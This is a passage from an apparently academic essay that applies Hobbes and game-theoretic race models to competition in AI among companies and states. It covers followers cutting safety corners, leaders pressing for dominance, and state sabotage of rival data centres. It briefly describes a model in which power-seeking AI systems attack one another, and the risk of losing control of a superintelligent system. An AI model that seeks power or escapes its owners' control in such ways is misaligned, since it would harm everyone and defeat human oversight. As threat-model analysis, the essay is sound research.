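In this model, the only drawback to staying in the race is the risk of disaster. Real research is expensive, and a follower that must pay for it may prefer to stop. Economists have studied this in patent races, where firms spend money on research and the first to make a discovery takes the whole prize.

Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) argue in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that a follower may quit even when its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. In their first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its research experience, and one firm starts slightly earlier than the other. The research is profitable for one firm but not for two. While both continue, the leader always has more experience, so it will be the first to expect a profit even against competition. From then on the leader will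 not quit, so the follower, which still expects a loss, will have to. The follower can foresee this, so it drops out at once, however small the leader's head start.

Hobbes thought that only irresistible power would make everybody else submit. Here a tiny advantage has the same effect, because the loser can leave safely and saves money by leaving. Nobody can leave safely in Hobbes's state of nature, since a man who stops competing can still be robbed or killed.

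The follower despairs only if it has no chance of becoming the favourite. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways in which it might leapfrog the leader. If research has several stages, the follower could make a lucky breakthrough in an early one. If firms learn about each other's progress only after a delay, it could sprint before the leader notices. To study the second possibility, they let each firm advance by one or two steps per period without seeing its rival's move in that period. Two steps in one period cost more than twice as much as one.

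Suppose the patent is worth 20, one step costs 1 and a sprint of two steps costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. The follower can draw level only if it sprints while the leader takes a single step, and it then has an even chance of getting the patent. In equilibrium, the leader sprints 70 per cent of the time, which makes the follower's expected profit zero whether it sprints or quits. The follower quits 80 per cent of the time. If it were two or more steps behind, it would always quit, since even a sprint would leave it behind. If the firms were level this close to the end, both would sprint.

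Once the follower has quit, the leader slows down again to save money, but an AI developer in the same position could use the time to work on safety. This supports the view that a leader has room for restraint, though that view is undermined if the follower gambles instead of quitting.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, go further and find that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all. Who wins depends on who is ahead, but also on how much each competitor values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A follower that values the prize much more than the leader does might not be the one to give up.

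Under uncertainty, followers get discouraged more gradually. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers find that the leader puts in more effort than the follower and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. In *Dynamic R&D Competition* (1987), Grossman and Shapiro get a similar result for a two-stage race. The leader does more research than the follower, and both do more if the follower catches up.

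In these models, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, a follower with almost no chance of winning does not take desperate risks. The predictions differ for a follower that is close behind. The patent models fit a company better than a state, because a company can run out of money and move into another business. Stafford and colleagues doubt that cost often decides a research race between states, because it is hard to find a historical case in which such a race became unsustainably expensive. Even a company may have reason to stay in an AI race that it expects to lose if customers will still buy the second-best system. It could then keep competing instead of quitting like the discouraged follower or gambling like the desperate one.

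### When a follower chooses a riskier method

In *Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices*, the leader invests more than the follower, but the follower is more likely to choose a risky line of research over a safer one that would take the same effort on average. A discouraged follower may therefore do less research while choosing projects that are less likely to work.

Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, gives a reason why a follower would choose a method it knows to be worse. Suppose two laboratories are trying to make a better superconductor and can work with either of two materials. The first material succeeds 50 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. If both laboratories work with the first material, they succeed or fail together, so the gap between them never changes. If the follower switches to the second, it has a 20 per cent chance of closing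 the gap by one step and a 30 per cent chance of falling another step behind. On average the gap widens, but the follower now has some chance of catching up, which it would not have with the first material.

With these numbers, switching benefits the follower only if closing the gap by a step would help it more than one and a half times as much as falling another step behind would hurt it. When one side is well ahead in Cabral's model, the follower gains more from a step forward than it loses from a step back, because the leader already earns as much as it can and the follower as little as it can. The follower will therefore accept a slightly worse material, though not necessarily one as much worse as in this example. The leader has the opposite preference and tries to choose the same material as the follower. Cabral compares this with a sailing race between two boats, in which the leading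 boat protects its lead by copying the other's course. The result is less certain with more than two competitors, because a leader cannot copy all of them. If one material is much better than the other, both laboratories will use it.

*R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) presents a related model in which competitors choose between a safe technology and a risky one, and gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe one and the follower the risky one. *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Anderson and Cabral, 2007) develops this idea. In an earlier version, *Dynamic Competition with Choice of Variance*, each player can change how much the gap between them varies but not which way it tends to move. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both players, not just the follower,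 take risks when neither is far ahead, so one of them soon becomes dominant.

A high-variance strategy need not be dangerous, however. A company that bets on an unusual way of training its models may waste its own money without putting anyone else at risk. Cabral's models are good evidence that a follower has reason to accept an uncertain method, but none of them includes a disaster, so showing that the method is also unsafe takes a further argument. The method seems likely to be unsafe if the follower gains time by skipping tests, and less likely if it does so by trying a new idea.

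### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited members of the public online, matched them in pairs and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. In every round, both participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each could see the other's past choices and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

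Unsafe also paid more in each round. Against a Safe opponent it earned a participant 2.4 units instead of 1, and against an Unsafe one, 2 instead of 0.6. The main prize of 100 units, worth £2, went to whoever was ahead at the end, or was split if they were level. Winners and tied participants then risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. A participant who always chose Unsafe and won under the highest maximum therefore had a 90 per cent chance of losing everything.

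Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the data supported neither. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but Unsafe made up about 56 per cent of choices after the first round in both groups. They also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict their choices in the race, but it did not. They added the 10 per cent group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group chose Unsafe about 64 per cent of the time, significantly more than the other two.

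The evidence about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis, not planned in advance, of 2,888 choices that 338 participants made from the second round onwards. It estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed with the participant's lead, each side's last choice, and several personal characteristics. The opponent's last choice had the clearest effect. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and this held in every version of the analysis that included the opponent's last choice.

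The effect of position is much less certain. In one full version of the analysis, which controls for each participant's first-round choice, the coefficient for being ahead is −0.296 (p = 0.048). When both participants have just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowers the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent, so each step behind raises them. Without the first-round choice, the coefficient is −0.238 (p = 0.113), which is not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. This is weak support for the paper's title, because the result becomes significant only when that variable is added, and nobody planned the analysis in advance.

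This effect also applies only after Safe choices. The analysis includes an interaction term, which lets the effect of a lead depend on what the participant has just done, and its coefficient is positive (0.466, p = 0.011). For a participant who has just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the effect of each extra step of lead is therefore −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170, which slightly raises the odds of choosing Unsafe again. Followers who have just chosen Unsafe in this situation are therefore no more likely to repeat it when they are further behind.

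In the simpler versions of the analysis, which assume position has the same effect whatever people have just done, the coefficient is positive (0.106 and 0.065) but not significant. One likely reason is that people get ahead by choosing Unsafe, so the leaders include many who were willing to take risks from the start. Winners tended to choose Unsafe more often than losers.

The experiment's rules also gave followers an unusual reason to be unsafe. Only winners and tied participants could suffer a setback, so somebody who expected to lose could choose Unsafe, earn more in every round and face no danger unless they caught up. The experiment therefore leaves out one of the main reasons a follower might hold back in Stafford and colleagues' model, where a follower's attempt can cause a disaster even if the follower never gets ahead.

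A setback also hurt only the participant who took the risk. In an AI race, one developer's accident may harm everybody, including people who are not competing. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it, so this difference alone does not make the experiment irrelevant. But lay people playing for a few pounds may not behave like company directors or governments, who have advisers, reputations and far more to lose. It would be unwise to infer from these choices how often a real follower would cut corners.

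Other studies of contests offer some evidence that people gamble when they are losing. Fernández Domingos and Han cite experiments in which people took greater risks when they had a low chance of winning or when the winner took most of the reward. Among work showing that risk-taking depends on a competitor's standing, they also cite Genakos and Pagliero's *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (2012), a field study of weightlifting. Competitive weightlifters have more experience and more at stake than volunteers in an online game, so they are probably a better guide to how serious competitors respond to their rank. But a follower whose gamble fails in an AI race might also ruin the results of its competitors, unlike a lifter who attempts too much weight.

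## The view that a leader presses for dominance

A leader whose rival may gamble or catch up has only a temporary advantage. It could use its lead to work on safety, or to try to make sure nobody can threaten it again. Hobbes thought that frightened people would choose dominance if they could get it. Equals can rarely achieve it, so inequality might make a conflict worse by giving one side a real chance of winning outright.

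### Conquest in Hobbes

In Hobbes's account, a man can stop anticipating once nobody left could endanger him. Among equals hardly anybody reaches that point, because an eleventh neighbour can still kill a man who has subdued ten. An AI leader with a large enough advantage might reach it and stop, but it would have to know that no rival could endanger it, and AI companies can hide their best systems. A leader that suspects a hidden rival therefore has reason to keep pressing for dominance long after it is safe.

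Hobbes also argues that a conqueror needs the conquered to promise obedience, in addition to winning. In chapter 20 of *Leviathan*, *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*, he compares states founded by agreement with states founded by force. People who agree on a sovereign do so because they fear one another, while conquered people submit to the man they fear. Since fear is the motive in both cases, Hobbes thinks both promises bind, and that the conqueror has all the rights of a sovereign whom people chose.

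The conqueror gets these rights from the promise, not from victory alone. Hobbes distinguishes a servant, who has promised to obey and whom the master trusts to move freely, from a captive in chains. The captive has no obligation to his master and may justly break his bonds and kill him. So a conqueror who relies on chains is still at war with the people he has beaten, and has to guard them for as long as he holds them.

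The weak will sometimes promise to obey. Hobbes says that when people are "manifestly too weak to defend themselves united", each may run away or submit, like a few soldiers surprised by an army. But he counts a family that nobody can subdue "without the hazard of war" as a small commonwealth of its own.

Chapter 31, *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, covers the extreme case. Hobbes argues that God's right to rule comes from his irresistible power, not from his having created us. By nature everybody had a right to rule everybody else, but people gave it up for their own safety because nobody could enforce it. A man of irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up, and could have ruled and defended everyone at his own discretion. He would not need the promise that an ordinary conqueror needs, and he would not owe anyone an explanation. Hobbes notes that God answers Job's complaints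 by pointing to his power, without accusing Job of any sin.

A party with irresistible power seems not to be in a state of nature, because it would itself be the common power that the state of nature lacks. A party that is merely much stronger is still in a state of nature if it cannot subdue the others without risking war. By this test, the United States and China will remain in a state of nature for as long as each can retaliate with nuclear weapons, even if American AI is far better. American AI companies, by contrast, already have a government over them, so one of them could dominate the others commercially but could not lawfully conquer them.

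### How much superior strength decides

Hobbes has little to say about the wide range of cases between equality and irresistible power. The economist Jack Hirshleifer, who studied these cases with a formula, defined anarchy in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources with no authority above them. He thought it could be a stable order in which each side divides its effort between producing and fighting. But it is fragile and can dissolve into formlessness or a hierarchy.

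Let F₁ and F₂ be the fighting strengths of two sides, and p₁ and p₂ their chances of winning. The odds depend on the ratio of their strengths and on an exponent, m, which measures decisiveness:

p₁/p₂ = (F₁/F₂)^m.

When m = 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, a simple case that appears in *The theory of contests*, a survey of such models. A side that makes three times its rival's effort then wins 75 per cent of the time. When m = 4, its odds are 3 to the fourth power, or 81 to 1, so it wins about 99 per cent of the time. Hirshleifer points out in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that the same formula can describe each side's share of a prize.

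This second reading shows why decisiveness matters so much when a contest continues. Suppose one side starts with three quarters of all resources, both sides always put the same proportion of their resources into fighting, and each round redivides the total according to the formula.

| Decisiveness (m) | Stronger side's chance of winning one fight | Weaker side's share of resources after two rounds |
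|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% | 43% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 4 | 99% | Almost nothing |

If the decisiveness parameter m is below 1, the two sides move back towards equality with each round. If m is above 1, the gap between them grows, because the winner uses its gains to win more. Hirshleifer accordingly finds that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns. Each side's income must also stay above the minimum it needs to survive. A company that can no longer pay for its next model may drop out even if decisiveness is low.

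Competition in AI could have this kind of feedback. If AI systems do most of the research on their successors, a better system helps its owner build an even better one. But the leader in research does not necessarily win everything else. A company with a slightly better product might take most of a market, while a country with a slightly better army might take only a few villages. The dominance view holds only if decisiveness is high in the contest for whatever the leader is trying to control.

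A leader's prospects also depend on whether the odds of winning follow the ratio of the two sides' efforts or, in the alternative that Hirshleifer discusses, the difference between them. Under that alternative, if a difference of 2 units gives odds of about 7 to 1, a difference of 4 gives about 55 to 1. Doubling both sides' efforts, from 3 against 1 to 6 against 2, would then raise the stronger side's chance of winning from 88 to 98 per cent, though the ratio has not changed. A leader in a fast-growing technology could therefore become dominant without growing any faster than its rival.

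### Why the weaker side may fight harder

The table assumes that both sides put the same proportion of their resources into the fight, but a poorer side has reason to put in more. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) observed that smaller or poorer contestants often improve their position relative to larger or richer ones. He argued that this happens because the poorer side gains more from fighting over wealth than from producing it. The richer side improves its relative position only if conflict is decisive enough.

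Suppose, for example, that one side has 75 units of resources and the other has 25. Each divides them between production and fighting. What they produce goes into a common pool, and their fighting efforts determine how they share it. With m = 1, the poorer side puts all 25 units into fighting. The richer side also puts in 25, because with any more it would lose more from lower production than it would gain from a larger share. It uses its other 50 units to produce 50, and each side gets 25, even though the richer side started with three times the resources.

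With m = 4, the poorer side again puts in everything, but the richer side now finds it worthwhile to put in about 35 units. It takes about 79 per cent of what remains, so its advantage grows from 3:1 to about 3.7:1. In this example, the richer side gains relative to the poorer side only if m is above about 3.4.

Larger gaps shrink too. Parrack estimated that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China. With a ratio of 9 to 1 in the same example and m = 1, the richer side ends up with only about 2.2 times as much as the poorer one. Computing power is only one of the resources that matter, so this is not a forecast, but it suggests that a large advantage in resources can produce a much smaller advantage in results.

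The paradox depends on the richer side holding back from the contest because it values the goods it could produce instead. A leader that thinks the winner will control the whole future has no reason to save its surplus for anything else, and could outspend its rival. So the paradox is a good reason to doubt that an ordinary leader will dominate, but a weaker reason to doubt that this kind of leader will.

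### The case for dominance through AI

Some people believe that a leader in AI would press for dominance. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a superiority sufficient for a state, a company or an AI system "to achieve complete world domination". People who want the United States to win an AI race usually avoid Bostrom's term, but Mateusz, in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that they are talking about the same thing.

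Aschenbrenner wants a lead for other reasons besides gaining time for safety work. In *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, and he fears that it could make a dictatorship permanent. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), his plan is for Washington to negotiate from a position of strength and then oversee an international system to keep superintelligence safe. In Hobbes's terms, the leader would become the sovereign that the competing states lack.

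In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposed a gentler "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would use this advantage to achieve military superiority, and would share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually, its adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing with a stronger enemy. This resembles the conquest of chapter 20 more than the irresistible power of chapter 31, because it would require the weaker states' consent, even if they had little choice.

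The argument is strongest if somebody is going to become dominant anyway, and much weaker if the likely alternative is that nobody does. If the alternative to American dominance is permanent Chinese dominance, a reluctant leader has as much reason to press for dominance as an ambitious one. Hobbes thought modest men came to invade their neighbours for the same kind of reason.

Whether a leader could dominate depends partly on timing. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a contest between AI systems that seek power for themselves. The first such system attacks the second as soon as it can, and succeeds if the second has not yet prepared a defence. It therefore wins if

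attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the follower is 15 days behind, an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. The follower's defence is ready on day 18, well before the attack. If the follower is instead 60 days behind and an attack takes 6 days, the leader wins easily. The time each system takes to become powerful enough to attack or defend does not matter, as long as it is the same for both.

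The condition favours the leader. Even if defence takes less time than attack, a long enough lag will leave the follower exposed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also note that in cyberwarfare an attacker needs only one weakness that the defender has missed, although a defender with enough resources may find nearly every weakness.

In the model, AI systems attack whenever they can. A government or company might not, so applying the model to them requires assuming that they are willing to. The model also assumes that the follower starts with no defence. A state that already has nuclear weapons does not need time to invent a way to hurt its attacker, so an AI lead of days or months might not be enough to disarm it.

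### Why a shared risk may not stop the leader

A leader that rushes to a decisive system might lose control of it and suffer along with everybody else. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a large shared risk would not restrain the leader. In Tan's model, two players choose when to deploy a powerful AI system. The first to deploy gets almost the whole prize, and a disaster harms both players equally, whoever causes it.

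Suppose that the prize is worth 100, that losing is worth 0, and that the first deployment has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster worth −1,000 to each side. A player that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. If its rival deploys first, it expects −200. Going first therefore leaves it 80 better off, even though its expected payoff is negative. If the disaster were worth −10,000 instead, the two figures would be −1,920 and −2,000, and the difference would still be 80, because the disaster is equally likely and equally bad for the player whichever side deploys first.

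Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes this region larger because more deployments then carry an expected loss, while players remain just as eager to go first. Tan therefore doubts that smaller accidents would slow the race, since they would leave the winner's advantage unchanged. Sharing the prize or making developers pay for disasters could help.

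The harm from a disaster cancels out only if the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. If a player that held back gave its rival time to be careful, and so reduced the chance from 20 to 10 per cent, it would expect −100 by waiting and −120 by going first. Waiting would then be better, and its advantage would grow with the severity of the disaster. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which two countries choose whether to cooperate before a race has begun. There, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of going first. So a shared risk may deter players from starting a race but do little to stop one that everybody takes for granted.

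A leader may also race because it thinks it is the safer competitor, which is called the Saviour's Trap. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, developers who do not care who wins take every precaution, but they also agree about how dangerous each system is. If developers disagree about the danger, each may race solely to prevent a disaster.

Suppose two developers are equally fast, and each believes that its own system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is careful and a 20 per cent chance if it races. Each also believes that its rival is incompetent, and that the rival's system therefore has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster whether or not the rival races. If only one developer races, it wins. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the chance of disaster as each developer sees it.

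| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 25% | 40% |
| Developer races | 20% | 30% |

Racing looks safer to each developer whatever its rival does, so both race. By each developer's own estimate, the risk of disaster is then 30 per cent, when it would have been 25 per cent if both had been careful. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though both want only safety. If they are in fact equally competent, so that either system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster when its developer is careful and 20 per cent when it races, they have doubled the danger.

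Hobbes describes the error behind this when he says that people see "their own wit at hand, and other men's at a distance". A developer knows its own precautions in detail but has to guess at its rival's. It might still be safer, and a leader that is much more careful than everyone else could reduce the danger by winning. But its confidence is poor evidence that it is safer, since a careless developer might be just as confident. Rendall and colleagues add that even responsible developers are likely to disagree about what is safe, in which case the least cautious one may decide the outcome for all.

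### The objections

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum criticised the case for dominance, and they developed their criticism with Rendall the following year. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most competent humans.) They think a country that races to build AGI may be overtaken, provoke a war, or lose control of its own AI.

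Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would last. A rival could steal the leader's methods, and better algorithms may eventually let many others build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. The leader would then have to keep suppressing new competitors, much as Hobbes's conqueror has to keep guarding captives who never promised to obey. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

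Mateusz questions whether great superiority is enough for control even while it lasts. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, but it didn't get the political result it wanted in any of them. In Iraq it overthrew the government within weeks, but had more trouble getting enough people to accept what followed. This is the difference between victory and submission that Hobbes describes in chapter 20. Mateusz also cites the Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal with Stone Age technology and have driven off visitors. This example is less convincing because, as Mateusz partly concedes, nobody has much to gain by subduing them.

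The leader's rivals will also respond before it becomes dominant. Rendall and colleagues complain that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would give in to intimidation and not launch a preventive attack. They think such an attack is fairly unlikely for now, partly because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It would become more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

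Supporters of dominance give a rival more reason to take desperate measures the more decisive they say the advantage will be, but if they say it will be less decisive, dominance no longer seems worth the risk. They could avoid this problem by keeping the project secret until it was too late to stop, but secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the system was safe and for the two countries to work together on safety research.

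Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the most important danger. A race leaves less time for alignment and takes money and people away from it. A racing government hopes that superintelligence will turn the anarchy among states into a hierarchy that it leads, but the AI system might end up at the top instead. Even if the system obeyed its owners, an American monopoly might give somebody inside the United States the means to become a dictator, which few of Aschenbrenner's readers who fear permanent Chinese rule would consider a success.

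Finally, they doubt that the contest is what its supporters think it is, because China did not appear to them, at least in public, to be racing towards superintelligence. They warn that China might start racing if it came to believe that the United States was.

These are good reasons for a leader not to press for dominance, but they give us less reason to expect that it won't. Hobbes's men attack each other even though it leaves them worse off, and a government that overrates its chances or its own virtue may still press for dominance.

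### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic bombs is a fairly close historical test of this view. The United States was the only country that had them from the summer of 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. It increasingly feared the Soviet Union and knew that its own lead would end. If leaders press for dominance while they can, the United States should have done so then.

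Some people wanted the United States to press for dominance after it built the atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would let no country that wasn't a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would destroy any such country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, not otherwise known as a militarist, suggested in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

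The official proposal was international control without the threat. The Acheson–Lilienthal report of March 1946 recommended an international authority to own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry. Bernard Baruch presented a stricter version to the United Nations in June. Under his plan, no permanent member of the Security Council could veto punishments for violations, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union replied that countries should ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls later. Neither side conceded enough to reach an agreement, and the plan failed.

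Moscow had reason to doubt this apparent restraint. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to stop its research and admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. If the arrangement had then broken down, only the United States would have known how to make a bomb. A follower that refuses a settlement because it would be left permanently inferior is behaving much as Hobbes expected of people who think they are anyone's equal.

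After that, the United States did not attack or issue an ultimatum. It had sent most of its wartime army home. It kept its atomic secrets, even from Britain, and built more bombs. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but he supplied the city by air rather than trying to break the blockade by force.

Historians give several compatible explanations. The United States had only around a dozen bombs in 1947, too few to be sure of defeating a country as large as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Voters were tired of war. Many officials also thought it wrong to start one, and NSC 68, a major strategy paper of 1950, called the idea repugnant to Americans. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), emphasises that Stalin took care to look unimpressed by the bomb so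 that Washington would not expect to gain anything by threatening him. Gar Alperovitz, in *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965), argued that American leaders did try to exploit the bomb, and used it on Japan partly to make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Other historians dispute this, but even if he was right, the attempt fell far short of conquest.

The episode is therefore strong evidence against the claim that any leader with a great advantage will press it as far as Hobbes's logic allows. It is weaker evidence about a leader whose advantage is decisive. In Hirshleifer's terms, a dozen bombs made the stronger side stronger without making a war very decisive, and the weaker side could still take something the stronger side valued. A government that expected its AI to disarm its rival at little cost would be more tempted to act than Truman was, and the act would perhaps be less obviously murderous.

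The monopoly also shows how a follower responds to being behind. Mateusz says that the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki caused the Soviet Union to build its own weapons. The Soviet project had begun during the war, but Stalin gave it far more money and labour after Hiroshima, even though much of his country was in ruins. The paradox of power predicts such effort from a poorer contestant, and spies inside the Manhattan Project made that effort more productive. In 1949 American intelligence still thought that mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. An American plan to act in the last years of the monopoly would therefore have come too late.

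## The view that the weak can still destroy the strong

A company with much better AI than its rivals still needs electricity, buildings, chips and staff, and a country that leads the world in AI still has cities. A follower may be able to destroy any of these even if its own AI is poor. If so, inequality in AI does little to weaken Hobbes's argument, which requires only that people be able to kill one another.

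The weak man in *Leviathan* kills the strong by "secret machination" or by "confederacy with others". An AI follower has equivalents of both, and some followers also have nuclear weapons. Each of these methods stops working once the leader is far enough ahead, but the lead required varies a good deal between methods.

### Nuclear weapons

In *The Logic of Leviathan* (1969), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that the spread of nuclear weapons was making relations between states more like Hobbes's state of nature. He thought equal vulnerability to nuclear attack was enough for this, even if their arsenals were unequal.

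States used to be much harder to destroy than individual people. Bull (1981), in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy*, cites the Prussian military theorist Clausewitz, who observed that a war never consists of a single blow and that a defeated state may recover. Nuclear weapons could now destroy a whole people at once. But Bull doubts that they are a "great equalizer", because their spread has not made states equally vulnerable. Most states have no nuclear weapons, so Gauthier's argument fits the United States and China much better than the United States and Brazil.

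Between two nuclear states, however, this equality can persist despite a very large difference in strength. Suppose the follower has 300 warheads and the leader destroys 95 per cent of them in a first strike. The follower fires the remaining 15, and the leader's defences have a 90 per cent chance of stopping each one. The chance of stopping all 15 is 0.9 to the fifteenth power, or about 21 per cent, so the leader has about a 79 per cent chance of losing at least one city. Even if its defences stopped 99 per cent of warheads, that chance would be about 14 per cent.

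Nuclear vulnerability also affects behaviour differently from the kind Hobbes described. A man who kills his neighbour in the state of nature has nothing more to fear from him, so striking first is attractive. A country with missiles hidden in submarines can strike back after an attack, so its enemy gains very little by striking first. Bull notes that many people think nuclear weapons have made the anarchy among states more tolerable, and that the fear of death has frozen the nuclear powers in the posture of gladiators without pushing them towards a world government. Gregory Kavka's *Nuclear Weapons and World Government* (1987) discusses the argument that this fear should push them towards one. Jaede's *Nature and Artifice in Hobbes's International Political Thought* (2015) suggests that an artificial equality of power could keep states largely at peace, whereas natural equality leads individuals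 into conflict.

Nuclear weapons do not help a follower much in the AI race itself. A follower such as China can credibly threaten to retaliate against an invasion, but nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war because an American company had released a better model. The follower has reason to go beyond deterring an invasion only if it thinks the leader's AI will eventually make its nuclear weapons useless.

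### Sabotage

A follower in that position could try to sabotage the leader's project before it is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will do this to each other and that the threat of it could keep the peace. They call the standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

A state that races for dominance threatens its rivals whether or not it succeeds. If it keeps control of a very powerful AI system, it can dominate them, and if it loses control, the system may harm everybody. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project, and a state that expects them to do so has less reason to start it.

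Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious attacks. A state would begin by spying and might then secretly interfere with the training of its rival's model. If that failed, it could openly attack data centres or their power supply, first by hacking and then with missiles. They think the target could do little to protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and a buried one would take three to five times as long to build and help push the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Attackers could also sabotage it during construction.

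A country can be years behind in AI and still have excellent spies and missiles, so the threat of sabotage could also survive a wide gap in AI. But sabotage does not always favour the weaker side. Suppose the leader has nine units of computing power and the follower has one. If each destroys half of the other's, the ratio is still nine to one. If each destroys one unit, the leader has eight left and the follower has none. The follower gains on the leader only if it does much more damage than it suffers, which is possible if the leader has put most of its computing power in one place. The leader may also have better AI for hacking.

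Hendrycks and colleagues think the standoff already exists, but that states will have to maintain it. Each side must know that the other is ready to attack, and both must agree on which attacks are more serious, so that neither mistakes a limited one for the start of a war. They propose that states build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also want states to let rivals inspect their data centres, so that nobody attacks one that only runs consumer services. AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site follows the rules.

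Detection is difficult even with these measures. Satellite images can show a new data centre but not a better training method in an old one. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves suggest that automated research could fit ten years of AI progress into one. At that speed, a follower whose information about the leader was two months out of date would have missed progress that used to take twenty months.

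The follower must also decide when to attack. Launching a nuclear missile is a definite event, but a leader could approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. A follower that set its threshold low would attack ordinary commercial projects, while one that set it high might act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that defining thresholds is a "wicked" problem, meaning an open-ended one with no purely technical solution.

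Proponents of sabotaging a rival's AI projects recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, so the victim might not notice the interference. But an attack that the victim never notices cannot deter it. Secret sabotage also risks escalation, because once both sides expect it, a government could mistake an ordinary fault for an attack and retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

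Nuclear deterrence works as long as nobody has to carry out the threat, but sabotage may have to succeed repeatedly, because a leader that thinks the prize is large enough will repair the damage and continue. If each attack has an 80 per cent chance of delaying a project by six months, the chance that four in a row succeed and delay it by two years is only about 41 per cent.

A commentary published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects the nuclear analogy. Like Tan, it argues that each side will launch an unsafe system to stop the other from launching first, so mutual destruction will no longer deter anybody. This goes too far as an objection to sabotage, since a state with no working data centres cannot launch anything. But a leader whose system was nearly finished might well respond to the threat of sabotage by hurrying. Sabotage could probably delay a large and visible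 project, but Hobbes credited the weakest man with a much greater power, the power to kill.

### Attacking before it is too late

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states fight. War is expensive, so there should be some settlement both sides would prefer. One of his answers is that a state growing stronger cannot commit itself to keeping a settlement once it can demand more. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause bargaining to break down in this way.

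Suppose two states divide 100 units of wealth every year for ten years. Either can start a war now, which costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything for all ten years. The follower has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so it expects 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 from war. From next year, the leader's AI will be so good that the follower would have no chance of winning. The leader will then be able to keep everything, so the most it can credibly offer for peace now is this year's 100. The follower attacks because it expects more from war than from peace.

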